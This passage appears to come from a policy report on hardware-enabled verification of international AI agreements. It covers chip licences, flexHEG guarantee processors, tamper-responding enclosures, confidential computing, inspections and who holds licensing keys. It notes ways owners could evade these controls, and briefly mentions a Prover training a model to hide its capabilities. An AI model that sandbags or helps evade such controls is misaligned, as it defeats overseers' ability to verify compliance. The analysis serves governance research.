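Neither January report gave a full design for a licence. In April, Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version he could in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. A manufacturer might be able to install it on existing chips within a year through a firmware update. Nvidia had already restricted some of its chips in 2021 to make them less useful for mining cryptocurrency. Petrie thought that had probably been harder than adding his licence would be, because the chips had to detect what kind of work they were doing.

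A licence in this design is a small file that identifies one chip, contains a licence number and specifies how many clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor) the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.

1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the owner has not gone back to an older version without the licensing rule.
2. It looks for a licence that names this chip and has a higher number than any it has used before. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
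3. It permanently records the licence number, so that the owner cannot use the file twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it works. At zero it halts and refuses to compute until the owner supplies another valid licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days.

The third step limits how short a licence can be. The chip has to record used licences where its owner cannot rewrite them, and Petrie suggests using tiny fuses that can burn only once. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence burned one of 100 fuses and the chip had to last five years, a licence would need to cover about 18 days on average. A regulator that discovered a dangerous project just after issuing a licence would have to wait that long for the chips to stop.

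The signer needs no connection to the machine. An owner could email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and carry the licences back to a computer that has never been online. But the signer can stop every chip it licenses by issuing no more licences. It could refuse one owner after an inspector finds chips missing, or withhold licences generally if a new model turns out to be dangerous. It could also make applicants state where the chips are and what they are for. Owners might stockpile licences as insurance, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue more only after seeing proof that the old ones have been used. That would leave an honest owner with little protection against a sudden refusal.

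Petrie left the choice of regulator open but ruled out the chip manufacturers, which might be reluctant to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. They could still distribute the licences. He also suggested that each licence might need signatures from several regulators, or perhaps from two-thirds of an approved group, mainly so that a thief who stole one key could not issue licences. The two-thirds rule would also prevent any one regulator in a group of three from shutting off a chip by refusing a licence, because the other two could approve it.

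The manufacturer could still put a different regulator in charge, because the chip accepts any newer firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and the firmware contains the regulator's public key. A government with authority over the manufacturer might order it to do so. Sharing out the licensing keys would not reassure a foreign buyer who feared this.

An owner with laboratory equipment could also bypass Petrie's licence, although Petrie thought it would be hard to alter thousands of chips reliably. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a successor design that would spread thousands of small security blocks through future chips. Each block would check for permission separately, so an attacker could not unlock the chip by disabling just one. This would make the licence harder to evade, but governments would still have to decide who should issue it.

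### The objection to one government's switch

In May 2024 Jai Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* criticized the January proposals on political grounds. It argued that the United States could impose its controls on the whole world, while other countries could not check whether it was also making unmonitored chips for itself or keeping a backdoor into everyone else's. It warned that controls introduced for national security might later serve other purposes, as when police adopt facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. The controls would also give China another reason to build its own chips, which might leave the United States able to monitor its allies but with little leverage over China.

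Vipra also argued that trust has to come before an agreement, and that hardware cannot produce it. The missile inspections at Votkinsk suggest that this is not always true, since the two governments trusted each other very little when the inspections began. But they had negotiated the terms together, and each could send its own people to the other's plant. A buyer who had to accept a licence as a condition of sale would have no similar say in the terms and no similar right to inspect the seller.

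### The flexHEG answer

Aarne and Petrie, who had both worked on licensing, published an outline of flexHEG in August 2024 with Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research funder. *Memo* (2024), a short call for research, argued for flexHEG on the grounds that if one AI disaster could be irreversible, punishing the culprit afterwards might be useless, and each rival would need to know in advance that no other could break the rules. An exporter's licence cannot give that assurance, because the exporter itself remains free to break them.

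*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out the design. Most of the parts had appeared in earlier proposals, but the new arrangement was meant to let rivals rely on the same device.

The memo included a tamper-responding enclosure because a state has laboratories that could defeat Petrie's firmware. Tamper-evident seals would be simpler to make, but inspectors would have to visit to check them, and governments have objected to foreign inspectors since at least Khrushchev's time. A chip that disabled itself when opened would not need such visits. The memo proposed this design in the hope of avoiding inspections, chip registries and location checks.

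Under the interim report's proposal, all parties would still monitor the factories that make the enclosures and guarantee processors, perhaps through random inspections. Someone could also divert AI chips before they went into their enclosures, unless each chip was built to work only with its own guarantee processor. A state would have fewer foreign inspectors near its data centres but might have more in its own or its suppliers' chip plants.

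To address fears of a backdoor, the interim report proposes publishing the guarantee processor's whole design, which auditors could compare with scans of randomly chosen processors. A more cautious version would use three processors from different manufacturers, which would act only when two agreed. The AI chip's design would probably remain a trade secret. The report accepts that the guarantee processor might not be able to rely on everything the chip reported, but it could at least control what went in and out of the chip.

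The rule on updates was meant to prevent control by one government. The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough members of an agreed group had signed them. If seven of ten signatories had to agree, for example, no country could tighten the rules alone. But the chips would also stop working without an update every three months, so any four signatories could halt everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Any seven could also vote out the other three, because an update could change the list of signatories. The outline does not name the members or set the number of votes, but the 2025 proposals addressed both questions.

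To limit the damage from such a vote, Petrie and colleagues proposed that every chip should always be able to return to a permanent basic rule. Their example rule restricts only how many chips may work together, with very slow connections to anything outside the group. This is close to the 256-chip product that the Commerce Department had suggested a year earlier, in 2023. The restriction was then a condition of buying an American chip, whereas here it would be the most that a hostile majority could impose on an owner. An owner could get around it by training a model made of several networks that exchange little data, with each network in a separate group. Petrie and colleagues expected such models to be less capable.

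An appendix to the interim report discusses surveillance. The device would never send information out without the owner's permission and could work without an internet connection. Petrie and colleagues admit that a government could still use such chips for mass surveillance and control, but point out that it could do the same by letting only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and ordering those companies to watch their customers. This is a fair reply to citizens worried about their own government, but it is less help to a country that imports its chips, because a foreign government usually cannot give orders to that country's cloud companies, while a majority of signatories could change the rules on its chips.

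The memo gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for convincing prototypes. When the interim report appeared, a demonstration device was being built from ordinary parts for less than $5,000, but it was not meant to be fully secure. ARIA then commissioned a longer study in three parts. The last, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), says that the device's most distinctive advantages would be in international governance. The think-tank report that Aarne had co-written a year earlier treated international governance as a later use.

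## 2025: the secrets an enclosure could expose and the designs meant to protect them

When rivals use a device to police an agreement, the Verifier wants to learn enough to know that the Prover is complying, while the Prover wants to reveal nothing that would help its rival in a conflict. Meeting one demand can make the other harder to meet, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attributed a substantial share of history's failures to limit weapons to this tradeoff.

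### The logic of the tradeoff

Coe and Vaynman think that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, explains too little, because a state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who come to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base they inspect.

Their examples include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to ensure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of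 the period covered only large warships, which each side could monitor through spies.

A hypothetical example shows how the tradeoff can prevent an agreement. Suppose the Prover would gain 10 units by cheating in secret and lose 40 if caught. To deter cheating, a check must catch it at least 25% of the time, so that the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 8 units to a Prover that complies. An inspection that catches 60% of cheating is a strong deterrent, but if it also exposes secrets worth 12 units, the Prover would be 4 units worse off than with no agreement and will refuse. An enclosure that catches 30% and exposes secrets worth 3 units still deters cheating and leaves the Prover 5 units better off than with no agreement, so it accepts.

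The enclosure works here only because the gain from cheating is modest. If an advance in AI doubled that gain to 20, the check would have to catch 50% of cheating. The enclosure would no longer be enough, and the Prover would still refuse the inspection.

In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, the check deters cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

A secret attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds within one period with probability λ. Success becomes obvious at once, and the Verifier notices an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. *S* is the surplus from the agreement, which a cheat stands to lose. *G* is how much better off a newly armed Prover would be than one facing punishment, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

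Raising τ requires the Prover to be more open, but the Verifier may then also learn how to win a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, the Verifier would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement, and a Prover who foresees this will not be that open. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of openness is high enough to deter the Prover from cheating and low enough not to tempt the Verifier to break the agreement.

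The model's results are also somewhat encouraging for engineers. If a check revealed only compliance, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. An ideal enclosure would be such a check.

Coe and Vaynman expect the tradeoff to be severe when the restricted activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or hard to distinguish from civilian work, and when other secrets are nearby. Restricted AI work is hard to distinguish from civilian work because the same chips do both. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined how such overlap affects arms control. Harack and colleagues list the article among works that judged the verification of AI politically infeasible, and object that these works did not consider ways of checking data without revealing it.

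Two of the model's simplifications fit AI hardware poorly. It treats each state as a single actor, and it ignores the cost of monitoring because that cost is usually trivial next to the cost of an arms race. But many of the secrets in an AI data centre belong to companies, which could lose their lead over competitors while the government gained security from the agreement. A state might therefore accept an agreement that its largest chip firm would oppose.

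Whether rivals reach an agreement can depend on domestic politics as well as secrets. Vaynman has since written a book arguing that domestic changes such as a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

### Whose secrets are at stake

In a report published on 3 July 2025, Harack and colleagues assumed that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for their most sensitive work and that treaties may have to cover even that work. They focused on state secrets because they reasoned that a method good enough to protect an army's secrets would usually protect companies and individuals too.

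An AI developer's obvious secret is its model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Harack and colleagues think the code that trains the model may be even more sensitive, because it contains the developer's discoveries. A Verifier allowed to ask whether the code uses a particular technique could learn a good deal from yes-or-no answers by asking about different techniques over time.

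Customers send business records and private questions to the same machines. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use carelessly designed hardware controls to watch citizens and suppress legitimate activity. They call for rules on which outsiders may see the information and how they may use it.

Armed forces worry about revealing where their chips are. If chips become crucial to military power, an inspector's list of their locations would double as a list of targets. Inspections might also expose a state that has been bluffing about its strength.

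The Verifier also has good reason to keep its tests secret, because a Prover that knows exactly how a model will be tested can train it to pass. But the Prover has good reason to examine the tests, because a secret test could be used for spying. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which would reveal a possible weakness in the Prover's forces.

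An inspector walking through the data centre is less of a threat than any of this. Using only human senses, an inspector would notice the layout, equipment and cabling, which are what the inspection is meant to check. A visitor could learn far more by looking around a weapons factory. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI hardware away from military sites. States that do so now will find it easier to accept inspections later.

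### Checking the chip or checking what surrounds it

Controls inside the AI chip are attractive because they sit where the computing happens and would be very hard to alter without great resources. The same chip could report on its work and require a hardware licence to run. But Harack and colleagues expect new controls of this kind to conflict with the chip companies' trade secrets.

Suppose Nvidia added a counter that reported how many operations each chip performed. A Chinese inspector would want to know that the counter was accurate and that the chip had no hidden functions that served the US government. Nobody can fully check a finished chip and still use it afterwards, so the inspector would have to follow the design from Nvidia's files through TSMC's factory. Both companies and their governments would resist this. American inspectors who wanted to examine a Huawei chip would meet the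 same resistance.

If the companies refused, the two governments could accept chips they had not fully verified, or use simpler chips made by older methods, which inspectors can image but which do AI work much more slowly. Random checks would help if a cheater had to alter many chips to gain anything, but they would be little use where one altered chip, in a part of the system that handles unencrypted data, could expose everything around it.

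Separate hardware around the chip avoids much of this difficulty. A device that monitors a network cable often doesn't need the most advanced transistors, so engineers from both countries could design it together and have an older factory make it. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused effort, compared with years for a new feature on the chip. The devices could also monitor chips already in use, which is the idea behind later proposals for retrofitted monitoring.

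Chips with some of the necessary features may arrive sooner than a complete new design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to three years for chips that can sign messages securely. Many existing chips can already sign messages, but it is unclear how well they would resist an attacker, so new chips might still be needed.

The main technical doubt about external devices is speed. Harack and colleagues do not know whether two rival states could trust today's fast network equipment, or whether equipment they did trust would be fast enough. One possible answer is to install two independently designed recorders, or three if a third party supplies one, and raise an alarm when their results differ. Only the Prover's recorder would keep a readable copy of the data. Each side would have to trust only the equipment it supplied, as in Simmons's scheme for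 nuclear test monitoring.

The two approaches can also support each other. Mauricio Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a layer of verification based on secure boot, which controls the system software that a chip runs. Disabling secure boot would have to leave evidence, which inspectors would look for on random visits unless the chip was tamper-proof. Casings or cameras around the server could catch tampering that the chip's own protections missed.

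### Private computing that the owner can later prove

The most ambitious design in the Oxford report would let a Prover keep its work completely private and still prove, when it chose to, exactly what its computers had done. Harack and colleagues call this verifiable confidential computing. Existing methods of "verifiable computing" can show that a machine did a particular calculation but not that it did nothing else, and a ban is of little use without that assurance. No known system fully achieves this ideal, so the report describes an approximation.

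The approximation depends on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file, and a common method produces 32 bytes whatever the file's size. The string does not reveal the file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file that produces the same string. If the Prover hands over the string today, it cannot show an altered file next year without being detected.

The scheme works as follows.

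1. Engineers from both sides inspect the Prover's data centre and a second one on neutral ground. Cameras and other sensors then watch for changes to the hardware.
2. Both buildings have a digital perimeter, which means that data cannot enter or leave without someone noticing.
3. The Prover trains or runs its models in its own data centre. The hardware makes commitments to the data, code and results, and the Verifier receives these short strings.
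4. The Prover later sends the full records to the neutral centre in encrypted form. Computers there recalculate the commitments and compare them with the ones the Verifier already has. If they differ, the records are not the originals.
5. The Verifier sends its tests, whose contents also stay hidden. Each side can read the other's code apart from the parts it has agreed may remain secret, and the Prover can refuse a test.
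6. The computers run the tests on the real records and give both sides the results.
7. The neutral centre deletes the records in a way that both sides can verify.

A rule might, for example, ban training models on certain documents about dangerous pathogens. The Verifier would keep its list of documents secret so that the Prover could not tailor its data to the test, and the Prover would keep its training data secret because the data were valuable. The neutral centre could compare the list with the data and report only whether it found a match.

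The Verifier could check a random sample instead of every record. If 1% of the records contained a violation, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The Prover could not swap the sampled records for compliant ones, because it committed to them before it knew which ones the Verifier would pick.

Confidential computing on the AI chips could produce the commitments. Leading chips already support it, so states could introduce this method fairly quickly, but they would have to trust the chips' manufacturer. Alternatively, devices on the network could record what enters and leaves each pod. This would work with chips that lack confidential computing, but nobody has built such a system yet.

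Harack and colleagues suggest using both. A cheat with a 20% chance of defeating one system and a 5% chance of defeating the other would have a 1% chance of defeating both (0.2 × 0.05). This assumes that the systems fail independently, which would be hard to guarantee if both relied on the same guards and building inspection.

The Prover could also protect its secrets by handing over commitments immediately but waiting months to open the records, by which time some secrets would matter less. The Verifier would prefer a shorter wait, because with a long one it might not discover a violation until the forbidden model had been in use for months. The two sides could start with a long delay and shorten it as they gained confidence. They could also exempt a limited number of sites or jobs at first.

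A stricter version would make the Prover wait instead. The hardware would encrypt a finished model with keys from both sides, and the Prover could not use it until the Verifier had run its checks and released its key. This would keep a forbidden model out of use, but it would also let a rival delay a product that was very expensive to train. If relations broke down during the checks, the Prover might never get the model back and would have to train it again.

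Even without this lock, the design has large gaps. It can test only rules that a computer can apply to digital records. It also cannot, on its own, verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because information could enter or leave through them. That excludes much of what AI agents now do. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a fact without revealing the data behind it, might one day replace much of the scheme, but in 2025 they required far too much computation to use at scale.

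Physical security is a more basic problem. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia did not intend confidential computing on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They also say that unrestricted access to the hardware by a great power would undermine every form of hardware governance. The scheme therefore depends on the inspections and cameras in its first step, however good the cryptography is.

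The sensors create risks of their own because detailed readings of a chip's power use can reveal data even when confidential computing is switched on. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest reporting only aggregate figures. They judge that no civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that reaching that standard would take years. Yet they estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year. The shorter estimate is more believable for commercial AI than for military AI, where the harm from one successful theft could outweigh the agreement's benefits.

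### Software or people as judges

The tests in this scheme are programs, and they can miss things. A test of a model's abilities shows only the minimum it can do, because people often discover new abilities months after a model's release. A dishonest Prover might also train a model to hide what it can do. The training code might reveal the deception, but it is the code the Prover most wants to keep secret.

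Harack and colleagues expect a long negotiation over such code. The Verifier would propose a test, and the Prover might refuse it because the result would reveal a discovery. The Verifier could explain the test more fully, but then the Prover might learn how to cheat on it. Either side could therefore appear to be acting in bad faith when it is protecting a real secret.

They offer several partial remedies. A country's own regulator could read the training code and publicly certify it, staking its reputation on the certificate's accuracy, though the certificate would mean little to a rival that saw the regulator as an arm of the government being checked. The developer could lodge a commitment to the code and publish the code itself after a few years, when competitors had probably caught up. Both sides could also use published tests to check whether a secret test measures what its owner claims.

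Human assessors could help when the software's results are unclear. They could consider the context, notice things the tests weren't designed to detect and investigate specific complaints. Governments have already accepted such arrangements for software. Microsoft, for example, lets them examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

Assessors' memories cannot be erased, so Harack and colleagues would have them work inside the neutral data centre and see only what the Prover had agreed to show them. For each question, an assessor would send out a single bit, yes or no. Afterwards, the assessor might have to stay out of government and leading AI companies for several years. In an extreme case, assessors might live and work in isolation for years, handling the most sensitive material first so that it was old by the time they left. The report considers such isolation unworkable in most situations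 but possibly worthwhile if it saved an important agreement from collapse.

Human assessors would also add little when the evidence is very large. A model or its training data can range from gigabytes to petabytes, so an assessor would have to rely on the same software that had failed to settle the question. Assessors would be more useful with short documents, such as a plan describing how a Prover intends to use a model.

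A one-bit verdict might not settle a political dispute. If an assessor reported that the Prover had broken the rules, the Verifier would have no evidence to show its allies or parliament, and the Prover could accuse the assessor of bias. Inspectors at Votkinsk could count the missile's stages, but governments would have to act on an AI assessor's finding when nobody else was allowed to see the basis for it.

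### Who may open a sealed rack

An inspector from the Verifier would have to watch every repair to a sealed rack, because the operator's technicians could otherwise tamper with the hardware while working on it.

The burden depends on how often chips fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre has 100,000 chips in racks of 72 and needs to replace 5% of them each year. It would replace 5,000 chips a year, or about 14 a day, and open the average rack about every 100 days. At a failure rate of 1%, it would replace about three chips a day. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million frontier AI chips exist. If all of them were in sealed racks, the 5% rate would require about 2,700 supervised repairs a day worldwide.

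The operator could open racks less often by leaving dead chips in place, provided the hardware could prove that they were off. If it waited until four chips in a rack had failed, the 100,000-chip data centre would need only three or four openings a day. But on average, about 1.5 of the 72 chips in each rack would be idle, a loss of 2.1%. Petrie and Aarne guessed that the industry would tolerate only 1–2% in extra costs without regulation, so this loss alone could use up that allowance, without counting the cost of casings and inspectors.

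Faults also make it harder to detect tampering. The Verifier could send each chip a signed challenge every few seconds and treat a missing reply as a warning, but Harack and colleagues caution that the chip may just have failed. Distinguishing failure from tampering would require other evidence, such as power or network readings. The Verifier would probably also want to know where removed chips went, in case somebody repaired them and used them outside the seals.

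Both sides could abuse the repair rules. A Prover might report false faults to get racks opened, and a Verifier might send inspectors late to slow down a competitor's data centre. Negotiators could set a maximum waiting time and let the operator proceed on camera if no inspector arrived, though this would weaken security somewhat. Harack and colleagues leave the overhead of supervised repairs to further research.

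### A military data centre with no known address

Repairs would be hardest in the sealed shipping containers that Harack and colleagues propose for armed forces, because an inspector cannot visit a container whose location is secret. At the same hypothetical failure rate of 5% a year, a container sealed for two years would lose almost a tenth of its chips. The owner could install spare chips at the start and design its software to keep running when chips fail.

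The container has to stay in contact with the Verifier to show that nobody has opened it. An agreement could require the owner to return the container for inspection if contact stopped for too long. A communications failure during a military crisis could then force a government to choose between recalling its computers and appearing to break the agreement.

The messages might reveal the container's location even if the owner relayed them through its own network. The sensors that detect tampering may also pick up sounds or electrical disturbances from outside. A reading that shows exactly when the signal from a known event reached the container helps show how far away the event was, and several such readings could identify the location.

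Harack and colleagues suggest shielding the container, using less precise sensors and blurring the times in the sensors' records. Software that both sides had checked could also analyse the readings privately and report only whether they showed tampering. Each of these protections has a drawback. For example, a sensor too crude to help locate the container may also miss a careful intruder. Harack and colleagues do not expect any of the protections to be perfect.

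Heat might be another clue. A single rack of 72 chips, each giving off up to 1,200 watts, could release more than 86 kilowatts, which the owner would have to disperse without drawing attention. A container connected to a large military base would be easier to cool and power, but its location would be easier to guess.

Armed forces might refuse to provide commitments to every byte they process, even with all these protections. Harack and colleagues think that rougher, aggregate information could still reassure a rival. They also describe how states could train models only in large data centres at known locations and use the hidden containers only to run finished models. A state that abandoned the agreement would leave its training centres open to attack, while its rival would still have some military AI after a surprise strike. Both states would therefore have less reason to strike first.

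This arrangement assumes that training new models changes the balance of power but running them does not. That was already doubtful in 2025, when "reasoning" models were improving their answers by doing more computation on each query. If that computation gives a state a military advantage, its rival will also want to limit what happens inside the containers, and will ask for more information from the machines their owner most wants to hide.

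## 2025: who would hold the keys, the inspections and the buildings

A government that allows a rival's seals in its data centres also has to trust whoever designed the seals and whoever decides what a broken seal means. Sealing AI hardware creates at least seven jobs, and each gives its holder a different way to cheat.

| Job | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|
| Approving the design | Leave in a weakness that nobody else knows about |
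| Watching production | Let altered devices through |
| Keeping the chip register | Leave chips out, or hand an enemy a list of targets |
| Inspecting seals | Overlook a broken seal, or spy on the site |
| Issuing licences | Shut down a rival's computers |
| Approving rule changes | Write rules that favour its own chips or models |
| Judging violations | Excuse an ally, or accuse an innocent state |

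The holder could be a national regulator, a rival state, an international body, a third state or a company. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would eventually have to create an international body for much of the work. Harack and colleagues take no position on that, but think such institutions are most useful when three or more states must cooperate in complicated ways. One organisation need not do all seven jobs, and states may prefer to divide them.

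### A design that rivals could both trust

Aarne and Petrie doubt that a security design that a chip company already sells would be good enough, though it would be the quickest choice. Companies mostly design against attackers weaker than a hostile state, and they rush to release chips before their competitors. They may also have integrated the security parts so closely with their other proprietary technology that no other manufacturer could copy them.

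Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid the secrecy by publishing their designs for security hardware. A government might still distrust them, because a designer can hide a weakness in a published design. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency did this with two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A design from any one country's regulator would attract the same suspicion.

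Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that engineers from rival states design some parts together from scratch and justify every choice to one another. A choice that nobody could justify would stand out. They think the casing needs this most, because engineers can often prove that software and chip logic are correct but have much less evidence for judging physical protection. An international body or a third state could host the project, as long as the rivals' own engineers checked the work.

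Rivals that could not work together might each build their own version of the parts. Suppose blocs A and B each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device contains both. All data pass through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A hidden function in A's processor would then achieve nothing unless B's had the same one. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the device if they believed A and B would not conspire.

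The component that compares the outputs needs a casing that both blocs trust. The proposed solution is to put one bloc's casing inside the other's, so that an intruder who knew a secret way through the first would still face the second. Alternatively, each bloc could design the casing for the other's chips. Bloc A would have good reason to make bloc B's casing strong, because it is meant to stop B from cheating. This exchange would not work for guarantee processors, since A could hide a flaw in the licensing function and later use it to restrict B's chips.

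If a device with duplicate processors locks whenever they disagree, either bloc can stop the other's machines by making its own processor give a wrong answer. The three-processor version in the 2024 flexHEG outline would prevent this but require a third manufacturer. Duplication also costs money. Aarne and Petrie imagine that a second set of parts might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%, twice what they think ordinary regulation could make the industry accept.

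### Watching the factory

A factory could still build something other than the approved design. Aarne and Petrie would put cameras in every plant involved, along with staff from each major bloc. The machines that make guarantee processors might be designed not to make any other chip until an official of the international body authorised it. An organisation other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and a random draw would decide which testing centre received each batch. A saboteur would have to alter several machines unnoticed, rig the draw and control the testing centre it picked.

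They would also publish these arrangements so that outsiders could look for weaknesses. Secrecy would add little protection, because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would already know the arrangements.

A company can't vouch for its own factory, and a national regulator might want the sabotage to succeed. Observers from rival blocs would at least watch one another, whether they worked for an international body or for their own governments. But getting them in could be hard, because Taiwan's government would have to let officials from China, which claims the island, into TSMC's factories. Guarantee processors could come from older factories elsewhere, but someone would still have to count the AI chips leaving TSMC.

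The last safeguard is to pick finished devices at random, perhaps 1 in 1,000, and examine them thoroughly. Inspectors would try to break into some to see whether they disable themselves, and would image the circuits of others in detail. If each device has a chance *p* of selection and a saboteur has altered *n* of them, inspectors will pick at least one altered device with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 altered devices, that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie mislabel this formula as the probability that inspectors pick none, which is 37%.

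| Altered devices | 1 in 100 tested | 1 in 1,000 tested | 1 in 10,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 39% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise any altered device in their sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by running the most expensive tests, such as full imaging, on only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten sampled devices, the last column would give the chance of finding a change that only imaging could reveal.

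Sampling, like other random checks, is better at catching preparations for a large training run than at preventing model theft, because one altered device may be enough to steal a model.

The plan also gives each customer a random mix of devices, so that a state that had slipped altered chips into production could not buy them all. If 1,000 devices in a million were altered and the state ordered 10,000, it would receive about ten altered ones, far too few to train a large model. But the random mix would work well for a spy who wanted an altered chip inside a rival's data centre, because a rival that ordered 10,000 devices would also receive about ten altered ones.

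### The register and the inspectors

Inspectors need to know which chips exist and who is responsible for them. Aarne and Petrie propose registering the sealed devices, other chips powerful enough for AI, data centres, chip factories and some of the machines inside those factories, and sending inspectors to a random selection of each. They would probably exempt gaming chips, which are hard to gather in large numbers without anyone noticing.

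The first chip census would rely on manufacturers' records. Aarne and Petrie expect it to find nearly all the chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of them. They concede, though, that a government could press its companies to falsify the records. Epoch AI, working from outside, could not find an owner for every chip, so the census would depend heavily on those private records.

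A chip company could supply the first list but might lose track of chips after a resale. A national regulator would know more but might leave out its own government's military machines. A rival state could misuse the list, and an international body's copy could leak. Harack and colleagues describe a less revealing arrangement, in which a state takes public responsibility for particular chips without saying exactly where they are. The other side could then demand to see some of them. If occasional visits were enough, inspectors could identify chips by marking them with glitter glue and photographing the random pattern, which would be hard to reproduce.

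Some chips will go missing, and a government might claim to have lost chips that it had moved to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie propose denying operating licences to missing chips so that nobody can use them. This works only if someone other than the suspected government issues the licences, or can at least see every licence that government issues.

Inspections could be direct, with a rival state or an international body examining the hardware, or indirect, with each country's own regulator examining it and outsiders checking the regulator. Harack and colleagues give two examples of how outsiders might do this. An international organisation could certify that a country had written the agreed standards into its laws, an approach with parallels in aviation, shipping and finance. Or countries could send experts to review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for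 their rules against money laundering. Verifiers would probably prefer direct inspections, which give more reliable information, while Provers would prefer indirect ones, which keep foreigners away from their most valuable secrets.

The choice between foreign inspectors and a domestic regulator matters most when a state stops complying. Foreign governments know at once if their inspectors lose access, but a domestic regulator could keep sending satisfactory reports for months after its own government had decided to cheat, and might not know about the cheating itself. Indirect verification through a domestic regulator therefore works better for rules on civilian companies, which a government may sincerely want to enforce, than for promises about the government's own machines. A private inspector would be no better if the Prover paid it, an arrangement British MPs complained about at Huawei's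 centre in Banbury.

Once the inspectors have left, rivals must rely on methods that need no permission. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, electricity use, customs and financial records, and tips from insiders. A determined government could evade most of these by putting the computers underground or inside a power station, pumping their heat into a large body of water, or using domestically made chips that never cross a border. Aarne and Petrie add that intelligence agencies could watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits.

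### Who issues the licences

A licensed chip stops working when its licence expires, so what a state would lose by leaving the agreement depends largely on who issues the licences. Harack and colleagues compare three arrangements.

In one arrangement, the Prover runs the licensing system and the Verifier monitors every licence issued. A Prover that left would keep all its computers and continue licensing them in private. States could easily join or leave such an agreement.

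If the Verifier issues the licences, a Prover that leaves the agreement loses the use of its chips when its current licences expire, unless it can break the locks. Engineers might easily bypass a simple lock on a rack's casing, but a well-made lock inside the chip could be extremely hard to bypass. The Verifier could also use its power over licences in any dispute, even one unrelated to AI.

Harack and colleagues think that two states might accept this if each held the other's licences, much as nuclear powers live with each other's missiles. In a more speculative version, the licence would also set how fast the chips ran, so that each side could answer a small offence by slowing the other's chips a little. The comparison with missiles is imperfect because governments hesitate to fire missiles when the result would be terrible and permanent, whereas refusing a licence is easy and reversible.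 A government might therefore refuse one in an ordinary trade dispute.

The third arrangement shares the power among several parties. Cryptographers can split a key so that, for example, any three of five holders can issue a licence. A Prover that left would still need other holders to issue its licences, so it would risk losing its chips here too. If all five had to agree, each would have a veto, and an attacker who destroyed one holder's site could end licensing for everyone. With three of five, the system would survive the loss of two sites, but any three holders could shut down another party's chips by refusing to sign.

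Aarne and Petrie suggest another rule, under which a licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running. The chip would stop only if all of them refused, which would protect a small country with one powerful ally. But each state on the list could always license its own chips, so the rule would restrain everyone except the states most able to build dangerous AI.

A company would make a poor issuer of licences because, as Petrie argued in 2024, it might not want to refuse a customer. A national regulator could use licences to disable stolen or smuggled chips within its own borders, but it could also disable the chips of any citizen or firm it disliked.

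### Who may change the rules

If chips only report on their work, governments have to respond to violations themselves. In what Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, so somebody has to approve changes to the rules. The 2024 outline gave this power to a fraction of an unnamed group of signatories. The 2025 version gives it to a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, who must all sign. Smaller countries could share one signature.

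Requiring unanimous consent protects each approver from the others. Under majority voting, the others could pass a rule that slowed one country's chips or forced it to share its technology, so Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to insist on a veto whatever the formal system. But a veto also lets the approver least worried about a danger block chip safeguards against it. A larger group is more likely to include a state that would do this, and will also take longer to agree.

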